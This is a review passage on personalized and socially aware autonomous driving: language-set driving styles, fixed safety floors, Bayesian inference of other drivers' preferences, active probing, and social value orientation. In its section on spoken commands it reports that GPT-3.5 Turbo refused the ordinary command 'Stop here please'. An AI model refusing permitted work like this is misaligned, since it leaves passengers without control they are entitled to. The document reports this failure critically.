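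The full system responded to instructions much more strongly than the others, mostly by slowing down when told to be conservative. With aggressive instructions, it was no faster on average than the version with fixed weights, but it accelerated harder and succeeded on fewer routes. Users who ask for speed may therefore get more risk without much extra speed.

Five people rated how well short clips matched the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Across all scenarios and styles, the ratings averaged 8.4 for Drive My Way, 7.7 for the StyleDrive labels and 6.9 for SimLingo. The criteria also included comfort and perceived safety, so someone who dislikes aggressive driving could give a low rating to a clip that followed the instruction perfectly.

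To test the long-term part, the researchers grouped drivers by their recorded driving and checked how often the car's driving fell into the right group. It did so on 92% of test routes for two drivers from the training data and on 83% for two new drivers. The rate was 25% to 58% for a baseline that adjusted its weights on speed and comfort for each driver. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled that of these four drivers, and the average ratings were 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

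The results for new drivers are encouraging because their driving was not in the training data. But only five of the 30 drivers were held out, and matching a driver to the right group is much easier than matching an individual's style. The evaluators also judged resemblance, not whether the driver would enjoy the ride, and Basu and colleagues found that these can be quite different.

### Talking to a real car

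Researchers have also tried language-based personalization on the road. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes Talk2Drive, which uses the language model GPT-4 to interpret what the driver says. Takeovers fell by at least 56.3% in every driving scenario and stopped altogether in some. According to Wang and colleagues, these were simplified intersection and parking scenarios with little traffic.

Some of that drop would happen even if the car learned nothing, because a driver who can say "slow down" has less reason to brake. Better evidence of personalization is that the takeover rate was 0.07 with a record of past interactions, compared with 0.14 to 0.29 without one.

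Cui and colleagues put a smaller model in a 2019 Lexus, partly because a remote model can take three or four seconds to respond. The model receives the user's spoken instruction, a camera image, and similar past instructions from that user with the feedback they gave. It outputs six numbers, three that determine how strongly the car corrects errors in its speed and three that determine how it balances accurate and smooth steering. Takeovers fell by up to 76.9%.

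Other systems use language to choose a style or a maneuver. *PADriver* (2025) uses text prompts to select fast, normal or slow driving in a highway simulator. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested Talk2Drive's published code on a computer with four language models and 30 spoken commands. With GPT-5.2, the average delay from speech to action was 3.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres. The longest delay, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was 105 seconds.

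Some errors were worse than delays. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". When the driver asked to slow down and move right, the speech recognizer produced an empty transcript and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The test was meant to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do, and newer models may respond faster. Still, language seems much better suited to setting a preference for the trip than to ordering a maneuver in traffic, and a command to stop should not depend on a language model.

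### Keeping safety limits fixed

A style setting should change which safe motion the car prefers, not which motions count as safe. One way to ensure this is to put a safety filter before the user's reward, as Motional's planner does, and give the filter a minimum that no user can lower:

choose the motion with the highest R_user, subject to margin ≥ max(m_floor, m_user)

Here the margin is the time-to-collision, m_floor is the minimum that engineers set for everyone, and m_user is the margin the user wants. The formula takes the larger of m_floor and m_user, so a nervous passenger can raise the margin, but no one can lower it below m_floor to save time.

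Suppose the car behind the slow truck now has three options:

| | Delay | Closeness | Margin | Cautious reward | Hurried reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 0 s | 2.0 | 0.9 s | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Overtake at the next gap | 3 s | 1.2 | 1.5 s | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| Wait | 6 s | 0 | No conflict | −1.2 | −3.0 |

With a minimum margin of 1.2 seconds, neither car overtakes now, because doing so would leave a margin of only 0.9 seconds. The hurried passenger's car overtakes at the next gap and the cautious passenger's car waits, so the two passengers still get different styles. If the minimum were lowered to 0.8 seconds for aggressive users, the hurried passenger's car would overtake immediately.

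Most of the published systems do not keep their limits fixed:

| System | What moves with the style | What stays fixed | Aggressive compared with conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDrive | Minimum time-to-collision in scoring | Scoring of collisions and of leaving the road | Collision score 97.4 and 98.2 |
| Drive My Way | Time-to-collision threshold and safety weight in training | No separate safety filter | Successful routes 67.4% and 71.6% |
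| STAGE | The network's steering, throttle and braking | No separate safety filter | Not reported |
| MAVERIC | Speed, following distance and lane changes | Controller limits on following distance and on hitting the car ahead | Collisions not reported |

StyleDrive's scores are for DiffusionDrive with one label fixed, and higher is better. MAVERIC comes closest to the fixed floor, but the limits Schrum and colleagues describe do not include speed, which changed most with aggressiveness. Whether a passenger may choose to exceed the speed limit is partly for regulators to decide. In Cui and colleagues' car, a separate planner chooses the path, which is a useful safeguard. The six numbers would still need their own limits, because a car that corrects its speed too weakly could get closer to the vehicle ahead than planned.

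The moving threshold may not have caused Drive My Way's extra failures. The version with fixed weights also had a threshold that moved with the instruction, and its success rate barely changed, though its driving barely changed either. The success rate fell only in the version where the instruction also changed the weights.

Even with a fixed floor, some styles are riskier than others. The hurried passenger's car will spend more time near the floor, where a small error in predicting another vehicle's movement is more dangerous. If the car overestimates every margin by 0.4 seconds, its overtake at the next gap actually has a margin of 1.1 seconds, which is below the floor, while the safety of waiting is unaffected. Engineers should therefore test the car at every setting and raise the floor if collisions increase at the most aggressive ones.

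### Several passengers, or a stranger

All of these systems adapt to one person at a time, but passengers may disagree. In the original truck example, averaging the cautious and hurried passengers' weights gives 0.35 for delay and 1.5 for closeness. Overtaking then scores −1.8 and waiting −2.1, so the car overtakes.

That result depends on the size of the passengers' weights, which has little to do with fairness. If the cautious passenger's weights were 0.4 and 4 instead of 0.2 and 2, their exchange rate would be the same, but the average would favor waiting, at −2.7 against −3.0. Larger weights can reflect more consistent answers, so averaging would give more influence to whoever answered more consistently.

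A more sensible rule might treat comfort and delay differently. The car could apply the strictest limits on acceleration and closeness that any passenger has set, since one carsick or frightened person can have a miserable trip. It would then choose the fastest motion within those limits. One very timid passenger could still make everyone late, so the group would need a way to override the passenger's limits, but never the minimum safety limits.

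A robotaxi has no data on a new passenger, and it can't learn from ten minutes of their driving if they can't drive or aren't allowed to. A questionnaire is more practical, but the one in Drive My Way includes demographic questions, so two people could get different rides because of their age or sex before either had expressed a preference. Asking directly about speed, motion sickness and following distance would avoid much of this.

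The car also needs a default for people who answer no questions. Most studies find that people want an automated car to drive somewhat more gently than they do, so a reasonable default is slightly gentler than average driving. The passenger could then adjust it with a slider during the first trip and answer a few preference queries to refine it for later trips.

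## Inferring what another driver wants

An automated vehicle can ask its passengers what they prefer and adapt to them over many trips, but it can only watch the driver in the next lane, and only for a few seconds. To merge ahead of that driver, it has to predict from how they drive in that time whether they will let it in.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, learn the parameters of drivers' rewards in advance as a starting point, then treat each driver's actions on the road as evidence about that driver's own parameters.

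### Updating a belief in traffic

The car starts with a list of candidate drivers, each with their own reward weights and a probability based on how common such drivers are in recorded traffic. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as it does with a passenger's answers, treating the traffic situation as the question and the other driver's response as the answer. To predict the driver's next motion, it averages the motions predicted for each candidate, weighted by the candidates' current probabilities.

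Suppose an automated car starts to move left, and a driver in the left lane is slightly behind it. That driver can ease off, which costs them 6 seconds, or hold their speed, which adds 1.2 units of closeness. This is the trade-off from the slow truck example, so a cautious driver eases off 77% of the time and a hurried one 14% of the time. If 70% of drivers on this road are cautious and the driver holds their speed, then

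P(cautious | holds speed) = 0.7 × 0.231 / (0.7 × 0.231 + 0.3 × 0.858) ≈ 39%

| What the car has seen | Driver is cautious | Driver will ease off next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 58% |
| Eased off once | 93% | 72% |
| Held speed once | 39% | 38% |
| Held speed twice | 15% | 23% |

The hard part is deciding what counts as one piece of evidence. If the car updated its estimate ten times a second, a driver's single decision to hold their speed would be counted five times in half a second. The probability that the driver is cautious would fall to 0.3%, which is far too low to infer from one decision.

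Researchers choose the candidates in different ways. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two, a cautious driver and an aggressive one. When the automated car is alongside and may merge, the cautious driver aims for a speed slightly below the car's, and the aggressive driver aims for one slightly above it. The program compares the real driver's acceleration with the acceleration expected of each type, allowing for some random variation. Other researchers use dozens of candidates or put a continuous distribution on a single trait. Most assume that the driver's type stays fixed during the encounter.

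### First the decision, then the motion

Easing off and holding speed are only rough descriptions, and a planner needs a prediction of the other car's position. Averaging the possible positions can give a useless prediction. If the other car will be either 10 metres ahead of the automated car in three seconds or 10 metres behind it, the average position is alongside, where the other car almost certainly won't be.

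Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by predicting a discrete decision first and the continuous motion second:

P(motion) = Σ P(decision) × P(motion | decision)

A driver already on the highway decides whether to yield or pass, and a merging driver decides whether to go in front or behind. Each decision has its own reward weights, because a driver who has decided to pass may care more about speed and less about a smooth ride. The features include speed, acceleration, jerk, distance to other cars and a goal position ahead of or behind the other vehicle. Merging in front also has a courtesy feature, which measures the added inconvenience to the driver being cut in on.

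The program first learns the weights for the motions, using Levine and Koltun's quadratic approximation, and then learns how drivers decide. One feature for the decision is how well the best motion under each option scores on the learned weights, so a driver is less likely to pass if even the best way of passing scores poorly. The method is called hierarchical because both stages use inverse reinforcement learning. Its predictions depend on what the automated car plans to do, so the planner can compare the likely responses to several plans.

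Sun and colleagues trained the model on 80 merges from Interstate 80 in California and kept another 54 for testing. On 20 test drives, the predicted path was on average 0.62 metres from the real one over three seconds.

They also compared three methods on 2,000 short clips, each with four possible patterns of motion. Lower scores are better.

| | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical IRL |
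|---|---|---|---|
| Error on what the driver really did | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive motions | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Missed dangerous motions | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

The hierarchical model had the best total but was the worst at predicting what the driver actually did. Its error there corresponds to giving the true pattern a probability of about 67%, compared with 76% for the neural network. Whether it is the better predictor therefore depends on how much the other two rows matter. They matter a lot for a planner, since false alarms make a car overly cautious and missed dangers can cause a crash.

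The model also assumes that the driver knows the automated car's plan. The driver can only guess it from the car's movements and signals, so the predictions are probably least reliable just before the car does something unexpected.

### Edging over to find out

Watching another driver reveals little when the automated car stays in the middle of its own lane. Holding speed then brings the other driver no closer to the car, so a cautious driver would do it 77% of the time and a hurried one 95% of the time. If the driver holds their speed, the probability that they are cautious falls only from 70% to 65%. When the car edged over, the same response lowered it to 39%.

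Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, developed a planner that makes such movements on purpose, which is called active probing. It maximizes

H(belief now) − H(belief afterwards) + λ × R_goal

H is entropy, so the first two terms reward the car for becoming less uncertain about the other driver. R_goal is the car's ordinary reward, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight. Before each move, the planner works out how each type of driver would respond and favors moves to which the types would respond differently.

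The researchers used the method to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones. They fitted one set of weights to people driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions by hand to represent a distracted driver. In three scenarios, the automated car edged toward the driver's lane on a highway, braked slightly in front of them, or inched into an intersection. The researchers expected an attentive driver to react and a distracted one to carry on.

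Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simple overhead-view simulator, either paying attention or playing a game on a phone. The automated car identified their state more accurately by probing than by only watching, which sometimes led it to the opposite conclusion. When it judged a driver to be distracted, it returned to its lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection.

This is reasonable evidence that probing helps, but the reported statistical significance is implausibly strong for a study of eight people, probably because the analysis counted many moments from each drive separately. The two states were also about as different as possible. Probing is riskiest with the drivers it is meant to detect, because someone looking at a phone may not react when a car brakes in front of them. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they note that probing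 could make a defensive driver more aggressive.

Passive watching also works poorly when a driver is stuck behind the automated car. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), Wang, Lyu and Dolan simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was following an automated car at 20 m/s. The program considered 30 possible desired speeds. From watching alone, it estimated 19.86 m/s, because the driver could not go any faster. When the car alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing, the estimate rose to 23.56 m/s.

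The probing took 50 seconds, far longer than most merges. The simulated driver also followed a standard car-following formula with a fixed desired speed, so the test could not show how a real person would react to a car that keeps changing its speed.

Too much probing wastes time and annoys people, so the planner has to limit it. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes the driver by one unknown number and penalizes the car by v / (1 + v), where v is the variance of its estimate of that number. The penalty falls from 0.5 when v is 1 to 0.09 when v is 0.1, so probing becomes less worthwhile as the estimate improves. The required safety margin also grows in proportion to v, which keeps the car further from drivers when its estimate is uncertain. In 5,000 simulations, 94.6% of merges succeeded and 1.2% ended in a collision, compared with 93.2% and 1.4% of intersection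 crossings. These were the best results among the methods compared, but a collision in roughly every 80 merges would be unacceptable on a road.

A separate reward for information can also lead the car to probe when the answer wouldn't change its plan. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) rewards the car for reducing uncertainty about both the driver's intent and their exact motion. The alternative is dual control, in which information counts only for how much it improves the rest of the drive. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) approximates this calculation by sampling possible futures, because the exact version is intractable for general driving problems. Zhu and colleagues do something similar for several vehicles and lanes. In their roundabout example, the car edges toward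 the outer lane to see whether another driver yields, and goes around again if the driver doesn't.

All of these methods have trouble when none of the candidates describes the driver, because Bayes' rule still concentrates probability on the one that fits best. The car's estimate then becomes more certain even though it is wrong, and in the method with the adjustable safety margin, the car also drives closer to the other vehicle.

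### Checking a driver model against real lane changes

Testing whether the candidates resemble real drivers doesn't require putting a car on the road. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the driver model from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. The model's four features are speed, lane position, distance from the road's edge and closeness to other cars. They fitted it separately to lane changes that drones had filmed on German highways.

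The data contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left. The fitting failed on 2,302 of them, or 41%, usually because it would have rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed. Each driver's real desired speed could not be known, so the fitting used the highest speed recorded for that driver.

They then placed each of the 3,279 fitted models in the scene it had learned from and gave it the other vehicles' real future paths. Every human driver in these scenes had changed lanes safely.

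| What the model did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

This tactical test measured whether the model chose the right maneuver. The operational test measured whether it carried out the maneuver as a person would. When the models changed lanes, they did so much closer to the vehicle ahead than people did. The average inverse time-to-collision was 0.47 per second for the models and 0.19 for people, equivalent to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds before a crash. The average headway was 0.85 seconds for the models and 1.05 for people. Models that stayed in their lane mostly tailgated, while human followers drifted back and forth around a preferred gap.

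Many of the collisions resulted from what the program learned from safe lane changes. A person who moves into a busy left lane gets close to the cars already there. The closeness feature had a fixed shape and ignored relative speed, so the program could fit this behavior only by giving closeness a low weight, as if the driver hardly minded being near other vehicles. With that weight, the model stayed in its lane and ran into the vehicle in front.

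The result is strong evidence against this version of the model, but weaker evidence against reward-based prediction in general. Each model learned from a single lane change and planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, which is about 6 metres at the average speed in the data. Few lane changes benefit the driver within 6 metres. Huang and colleagues' highway model predicted real drivers fairly well. It scored five-second motions, used headway as a feature and had a crash weight set by hand. Siebinga and colleagues argue that a model with different features needs its own validation, and they recommend features such as time-to-collision. They did not test how a planner would perform with the faulty predictions.

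Their separation of maneuver from execution also helps in judging other results. Even an average error of 0.62 metres, like that of the hierarchical model, can be the difference between a near miss and a collision in a lane change.

### Other reasons for holding speed

A more basic objection is that drivers may not be maximizing a reward at all. They might satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. They might also fail to notice a change or act out of habit. These different causes can produce the same action, as with the driver who held their speed when the automated car edged over.

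| Account | Why the driver held their speed | What the car might see next |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing a reward | They care more about 6 seconds than about extra room | They hold their speed in other tight gaps too |
| Satisficing | The gap is still big enough for them | They ease off as soon as it shrinks further |
| Perceptual limits | They haven't noticed the car moving | They react late, or only to the turn signal |
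| Habit | They always drive this stretch at this speed | Their speed depends on the road more than on traffic |

Only the first case should lead the car to infer that the driver is in a hurry, but a planner that models only rewards would infer this in all four.

A driver may not yet notice that a gap is closing, even when sensors can measure the closing speed directly. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 2 m/s, grows in the following driver's view by less than a tenth of a degree per second. Experiments in overhead-view simulators wouldn't reveal this problem, because participants see the whole scene from above and, as Siebinga and colleagues point out, don't see other cars get larger as they approach.

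The drifting gaps in the German data are consistent with drivers correcting their headway only when it is noticeably wrong. They may do this because a roughly correct gap is good enough for them or because they can't perceive smaller errors. Social rules also affect behavior, since German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free. The researchers left out lane changes to the right because nothing in the reward could explain them.

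A reward function can account for all of this if it includes a range of equally good gaps, a penalty for corrections, noisy perception and a feature for the traffic rule. But each addition gives the program more ways to explain the same few seconds of driving. For an automated car, it is more practical to compare how well the models predict driving in situations they weren't fitted to.

### Reward models and neural predictors

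The main alternative is to train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where each vehicle will go, without inferring a reward. Such networks often output several possible paths with a probability for each, so they can also represent a choice between yielding and passing. Sun and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence of how well these networks work today, because it used only 80 training merges. A reward with only a few weights has a large advantage with so little data, and that advantage should shrink or disappear with millions of recorded drives.

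More data doesn't help predict events that the recordings leave out. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, combined neural networks with a standard car-following formula to predict traffic around a merging car. The predictions failed when vehicles came close to colliding, because the training data contained no collisions. Cutting in front of a fast car could be catastrophic in the simulator even when it looked reasonable in the predictions. The researchers therefore penalized the planner whenever the time-to-collision or headway to the car behind fell below a minimum, which kept it away from situations where the predictions were unreliable.

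Reward models have the same gap in their data, as the crashes in the German lane-change test show. But an engineer can see that a reward model's weight on closeness is too low and correct it, while a fault in a neural network is much harder to find. Reward models can also adapt to a new driver by changing a few numbers. A network is likely to be more accurate in ordinary traffic, where there are plenty of examples to learn from. However, a planner also needs to predict how people would respond to maneuvers that human drivers rarely attempt, and a low average error on recorded traffic is weak evidence that a model can do this.

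## Estimating how selfish or considerate another driver is

Many driver models put weights only on the driver's own delay, comfort and safety. A driver who fit such a model would slow down for a stranger only if keeping the same speed put the driver at risk too. But real drivers often open gaps for merging cars. A courtesy feature, like the one Sun and colleagues used for merging, captures some of this behavior. A more general approach adds the other person's reward to the driver's own and uses one angle to set how much the other person's reward counts.

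### An angle from social psychology

The angle is called social value orientation (SVO), and psychologists developed it to describe how people divide money between themselves and a stranger. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) traces it to a geometric model by Griesinger. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test with six choices, each a range of possible splits. In one, a person keeps between 50 and 100 points and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The score is

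SVO = arctan((average given − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 80 points on average and gives the other person 70 has a score of arctan(20/30), or about 34 degrees. Across several tests, about 59% of participants scored as prosocial, meaning they cared about both people's outcomes, and 35% as individualistic.

The score is stable but predicts behavior only weakly. When people took the test again a week later, their two scores correlated at .915. In a separate group of 100 people, the score correlated at .239 with whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma for real money, so it explained about 6% of the variation in cooperation. Those participants could see the exact payoffs of their choices, which drivers can't.

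In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019), the angle φ enters a driver's reward like this:

g = cos(φ)·(own reward) + sin(φ)·(other's reward)

The ratio of the two weights, tan(φ), is how much a driver values the other driver's reward relative to their own. When φ is 45 degrees, the two rewards count equally, and when it is 18 degrees, the other driver's reward counts about a third as much.

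Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Slowing down to let it turn lowers the oncoming driver's own reward by 1. If the driver holds their speed instead, the turning car has to wait, which lowers its reward by 3. The oncoming driver's combined reward is then −cos(φ) for yielding and −3·sin(φ) for holding their speed, so yielding is better when φ is more than about 18 degrees (tan(φ) > 1/3).

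| Type | Angle | Yield | Hold speed | Chance of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −0.71 | 2.12 | 6% |
| Egoistic | 0° | −1.00 | 0 | 27% |
| At the threshold | 18.4° | −0.95 | −0.95 | 50% |
| Prosocial | 45° | −0.71 | −2.12 | 80% |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | −3.00 | 95% |

The last column uses the noisily rational formula. The competitive driver gains from the other car's delay, which is why holding their speed has a positive score. (These angles don't match the psychological test's scale, on which a perfect altruist scores only 61 degrees because of the particular splits it offers.)

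The threshold depends on how much each driver gains or loses. If the oncoming driver lost 3 units by yielding and the turning car gained only 1, the oncoming driver would yield only with an angle above about 72 degrees. A prosocial driver would rightly keep going, because yielding would make the two drivers worse off in total.

### From observed motion to a plan

Schwarting and colleagues first learn the drivers' rewards from recorded traffic using inverse reinforcement learning. On the road, the automated car then repeats these steps:

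1. Observe the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars.
2. For each candidate angle, predict how the other driver would have moved, and compare the prediction with what they did. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
3. Choose an angle for the automated car itself.
4. Predict every car's motion and plan the automated car's own motion together, subject to safety constraints.
5. Carry out the plan, then start again.

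Step 2 applies a form of the online inference used for reward weights to a single unknown number. Step 4 treats driving as a game in which each driver's best response depends on what the others do. A simple way to solve the game is to compute one driver's best response, then the other's best response to that, and so on until neither would change, which is a Nash equilibrium. This can take too many rounds to use in a moving car, so Schwarting and colleagues combine the conditions for every driver's best response into one optimization problem and solve that instead.

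There can be more than one equilibrium, so finding one doesn't always settle who goes first. In the left-turn example, suppose each driver would lose 100 units in a collision. The turning car could go while the oncoming driver slows down, or it could wait while the oncoming driver carries on, and both outcomes are equilibria. The second is an equilibrium even if the oncoming driver is prosocial, because slowing down helps nobody if the turning car is going to wait. The 18-degree threshold applies only if the turning car will go as soon as it sees the oncoming driver slow down. The optimization finds a local solution, so when there is more than one equilibrium, its prediction probably depends on where the search starts.

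In simulation, the method could accurately estimate a driver's angle only while the two cars affected each other. For a simulated driver with a true angle of 80 degrees, the estimate was poor while the automated car was far from the end of its lane, became accurate as the merge approached, and drifted from the true value afterwards.

### What 92 merges show

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges onto US Highway 101, from the same collection of recordings they had used to learn the rewards. They compared four models by mean squared position error, expressing each model's error relative to that of the first.

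| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No game: each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

Estimating the SVO angle reduced squared error by about 20% compared with the game in which everyone is egoistic. This is a better measure of what SVO adds than the headline 25% reduction, which is relative to the model with no game. Because both figures are for squared error, a typical error in metres would fall by less, about 11% relative to the egoistic game and 13% relative to the model with no game.

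Adding a parameter that is fitted to each driver is likely to improve a model's predictions somewhat. None of the four models had a different parameter of this kind, such as the driver's desired speed, so the comparison can't show that the angle measures consideration for others. It does show that estimating the angle helps prediction, which may be all a planner needs in traffic like this.

The angle also changed a lot within a single merge. In one example, both drivers looked egoistic at two seconds, and the driver in the through lane left too small a gap. By five seconds that driver had dropped back and looked prosocial, but after the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. Since the trait hardly changes in a week, it shouldn't change twice in a few seconds. The angle is probably closer to a running estimate of whether the driver is making room at the moment.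 This is supported by the finding that an estimate that could change beat the best fixed angle.

### Other reasons for not yielding

A car can mistake another driver's urgency for selfishness. An oncoming driver with an angle of 30 degrees would normally yield to the turning car. But if they are late for work and the delay costs them 2 units instead of 1, the threshold for yielding rises to about 34 degrees and they keep going. If the turning car still assumes a cost of 1, it will conclude that their angle is below 18 degrees.

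In the paper, merging drivers had significantly more competitive angles than drivers who weren't merging (p < .002). This may be because a merging driver is running out of lane, so failing to get in is much worse for them than a short delay is for someone already on the highway. The same drivers might look considerate a minute later, when someone else is trying to merge.

Drivers can also misjudge what the other person stands to lose. If the oncoming driver thinks the turning car will lose only half a unit by waiting, even a prosocial driver will hold their speed, because the threshold is then 63 degrees. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes a related objection, that drivers generally can't observe each other's goals. It argues that consideration on the road can realistically apply only to things a driver can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort.

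The oncoming driver usually has priority over a car turning left, so they may just be following the rules by holding their speed. As in a lane change, they may also not have noticed the other car.

Overestimating a driver's consideration is more dangerous than underestimating it. Someone who slows down while reading a message looks considerate, but if the automated car relies on this and turns in front of them, they may not brake when they need to. An estimate of consideration should therefore never replace a check that the gap is safe even if the other driver does not react.

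A single angle also leaves out how much a driver cares overall. *SocialDriveGen* points out that the angle therefore fails to separate reckless drivers, who care little about anyone's outcome including their own, from selfish ones, who care a lot about their own, so it uses two separate scales. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) gives a driver four social motives, which it calls self-interest, pride, inquiry and beneficence, but that many are hard to estimate from a few seconds of motion.

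### Angles that mostly measure speed

Later systems often estimate the angle in ways that have less to do with preferences. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, calculate it from how far each car moves between two moments:

φ = arctan(distance moved by the other car / distance moved by this car)

A driver travelling at 20 m/s next to a merging car travelling at 25 m/s gets an angle of 51 degrees. If the speeds are swapped, the angle is 39 degrees. A driver stuck behind a slow truck would therefore look generous.

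In 36 lane-change conflicts from the US-101 recordings, the researchers found that the 16 drivers who yielded had more prosocial angles than the 20 who passed. This finding is close to circular, because a driver who slows down gets a higher angle by definition, and the angle was also one of the criteria for labeling a driver as yielding. Their model also takes relative speed as an input and treats it and the angle as independent evidence, so it probably counts some of the same information twice.

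With the estimates, their simulated car crashed in 7.5% of 5,000 lane-change tests, compared with 14.8% for the best alternative and 16.7% for the same learning method without the estimates. But none of the alternatives estimated whether the other driver would yield, so a model that predicted this from speed and distance alone might have done equally well. The other vehicles also followed standard traffic formulas, so they had no social preferences to detect.

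*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) infers the angle with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and passes it to a neural network that generates possible paths. On the American recordings, the average error of the best path was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the strongest alternative. On German highways it was 0.24 metres, compared with 0.31. Zhou and colleagues also report that the estimated angle improved accuracy in tests that removed parts of the system.

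Zhou and colleagues' example of a merge is a good reason not to interpret the angle literally. The estimate for a car moving at about 7 m/s starts near 0 degrees and rises to about 135 as another car slows down to merge near it. At 135 degrees the weight on a driver's own reward is negative, so this driver would be trying to make their own trip worse. After the merge, both cars speed up, but Zhou and colleagues explain this behavior in opposite ways. They attribute the rise in the merging car's estimate toward 135 degrees to mutual benefit, and the fall in the other car's estimate to about 22 degrees to renewed self-interest. The network may well have learned to use the angle as a summary of recent motion, which would improve its predictions whether or not the angle measures consideration.

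The evidence also comes from few places. The 92 merges and the 36 conflicts are both from US-101, and SocialTraj adds another Californian highway and six sites in Germany. Drivers probably let others in more readily in some cities and countries than in others, so an engineer would at least need to check the rewards and the usual range of angles locally.

### Giving cars a set angle

Engineers can choose an automated car's own angle, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists methods that train several cars together by trial and error, using rewards that include altruism or courtesy. Wang and colleagues describe similar work by Crosato and colleagues on cars and pedestrians, and by Tong and colleagues on intersections without signals.

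*Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues) simulates a computer that schedules cars through an intersection. The computer starts with the cars in order of arrival, then swaps two neighboring cars in the queue if the swap would raise each car's own combined reward. If a swap delays the first car by 1 second and saves the second car 3 seconds, the first car's combined reward rises only if its angle is above the same 18-degree threshold as in the left turn.

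| Policy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5.25 s |
| Swaps, all cars egoistic | 4.94 s |
| Swaps, a mixture of angles | 4.43 s |
| Swaps, all cars prosocial | 4.07 s |

With prosocial cars, waits were 22% shorter than under first come, first served, but some human drivers waited longer. Human drivers didn't tell the computer where they were going, so it had to reserve the whole intersection for each of them, and swaps therefore tended to favor the automated cars.

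### Which angle an automated car should have

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but that the user could also set the angle, or the car could become more competitive when merging. They want the car to be predictable, by which they mean that it drives as people expect. Being prosocial and being predictable can conflict, since the merging drivers in their data were more competitive than the others.

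A sensible default is 45 degrees. If the two rewards use comparable units, a car with that angle yields exactly when doing so raises the combined reward of both road users. At 80 degrees, it would give up 5 units of its own reward to increase someone else's by 1, which is unfair to its passengers.

The total should include everyone affected. Suppose three cars are following the oncoming driver in the left-turn example, and each would also lose 1 unit if that driver slowed down. If the driver yielded, the turning car would gain 3 units, but the followers would lose 3 in total and the driver would lose 1. No angle between 0 and 90 degrees would make yielding worthwhile, although a car that considered only the turning vehicle would yield. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) addresses this in a model of a traffic bottleneck by replacing the other driver's reward with the extra delay that a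 choice causes for everyone.

Research on route choice also suggests a middle value. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), simulated automated cars that minimized only their own travel time made human drivers' trips longer in both road networks tested, whatever share of the traffic was automated. Putting too much weight on others increased travel times for the automated cars and for traffic as a whole. Choosing a route is a different decision from choosing a gap, so these results don't establish what the angle should be in a merge.

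The best angle may also depend on the other person. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played 3,456 short games in which a pedestrian and a vehicle each tried to cross first without colliding. Games went best when the two players' angles quickly came to add up to about 90 degrees, so that one went and the other gave way. The angles again came from distance and speed. By the paper's formula, they add up to 90 degrees when one player is faster than average by as much as the other is slower, so the finding is mostly that games go better when exactly one player slows down.

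They then built a policy to follow this principle, make the outcome obvious early and take account of who was better placed to go first. When it played with people, the combined score was 43% higher than when two people played together, and 12% higher than with a policy that simply prioritized avoiding collisions. When the policy played a copy of itself, it needed the rule about who was better placed, because two identical players otherwise have no way to settle who goes first. Two automated cars from the same manufacturer would have the same problem, and giving both an angle of 45 degrees wouldn't solve it.

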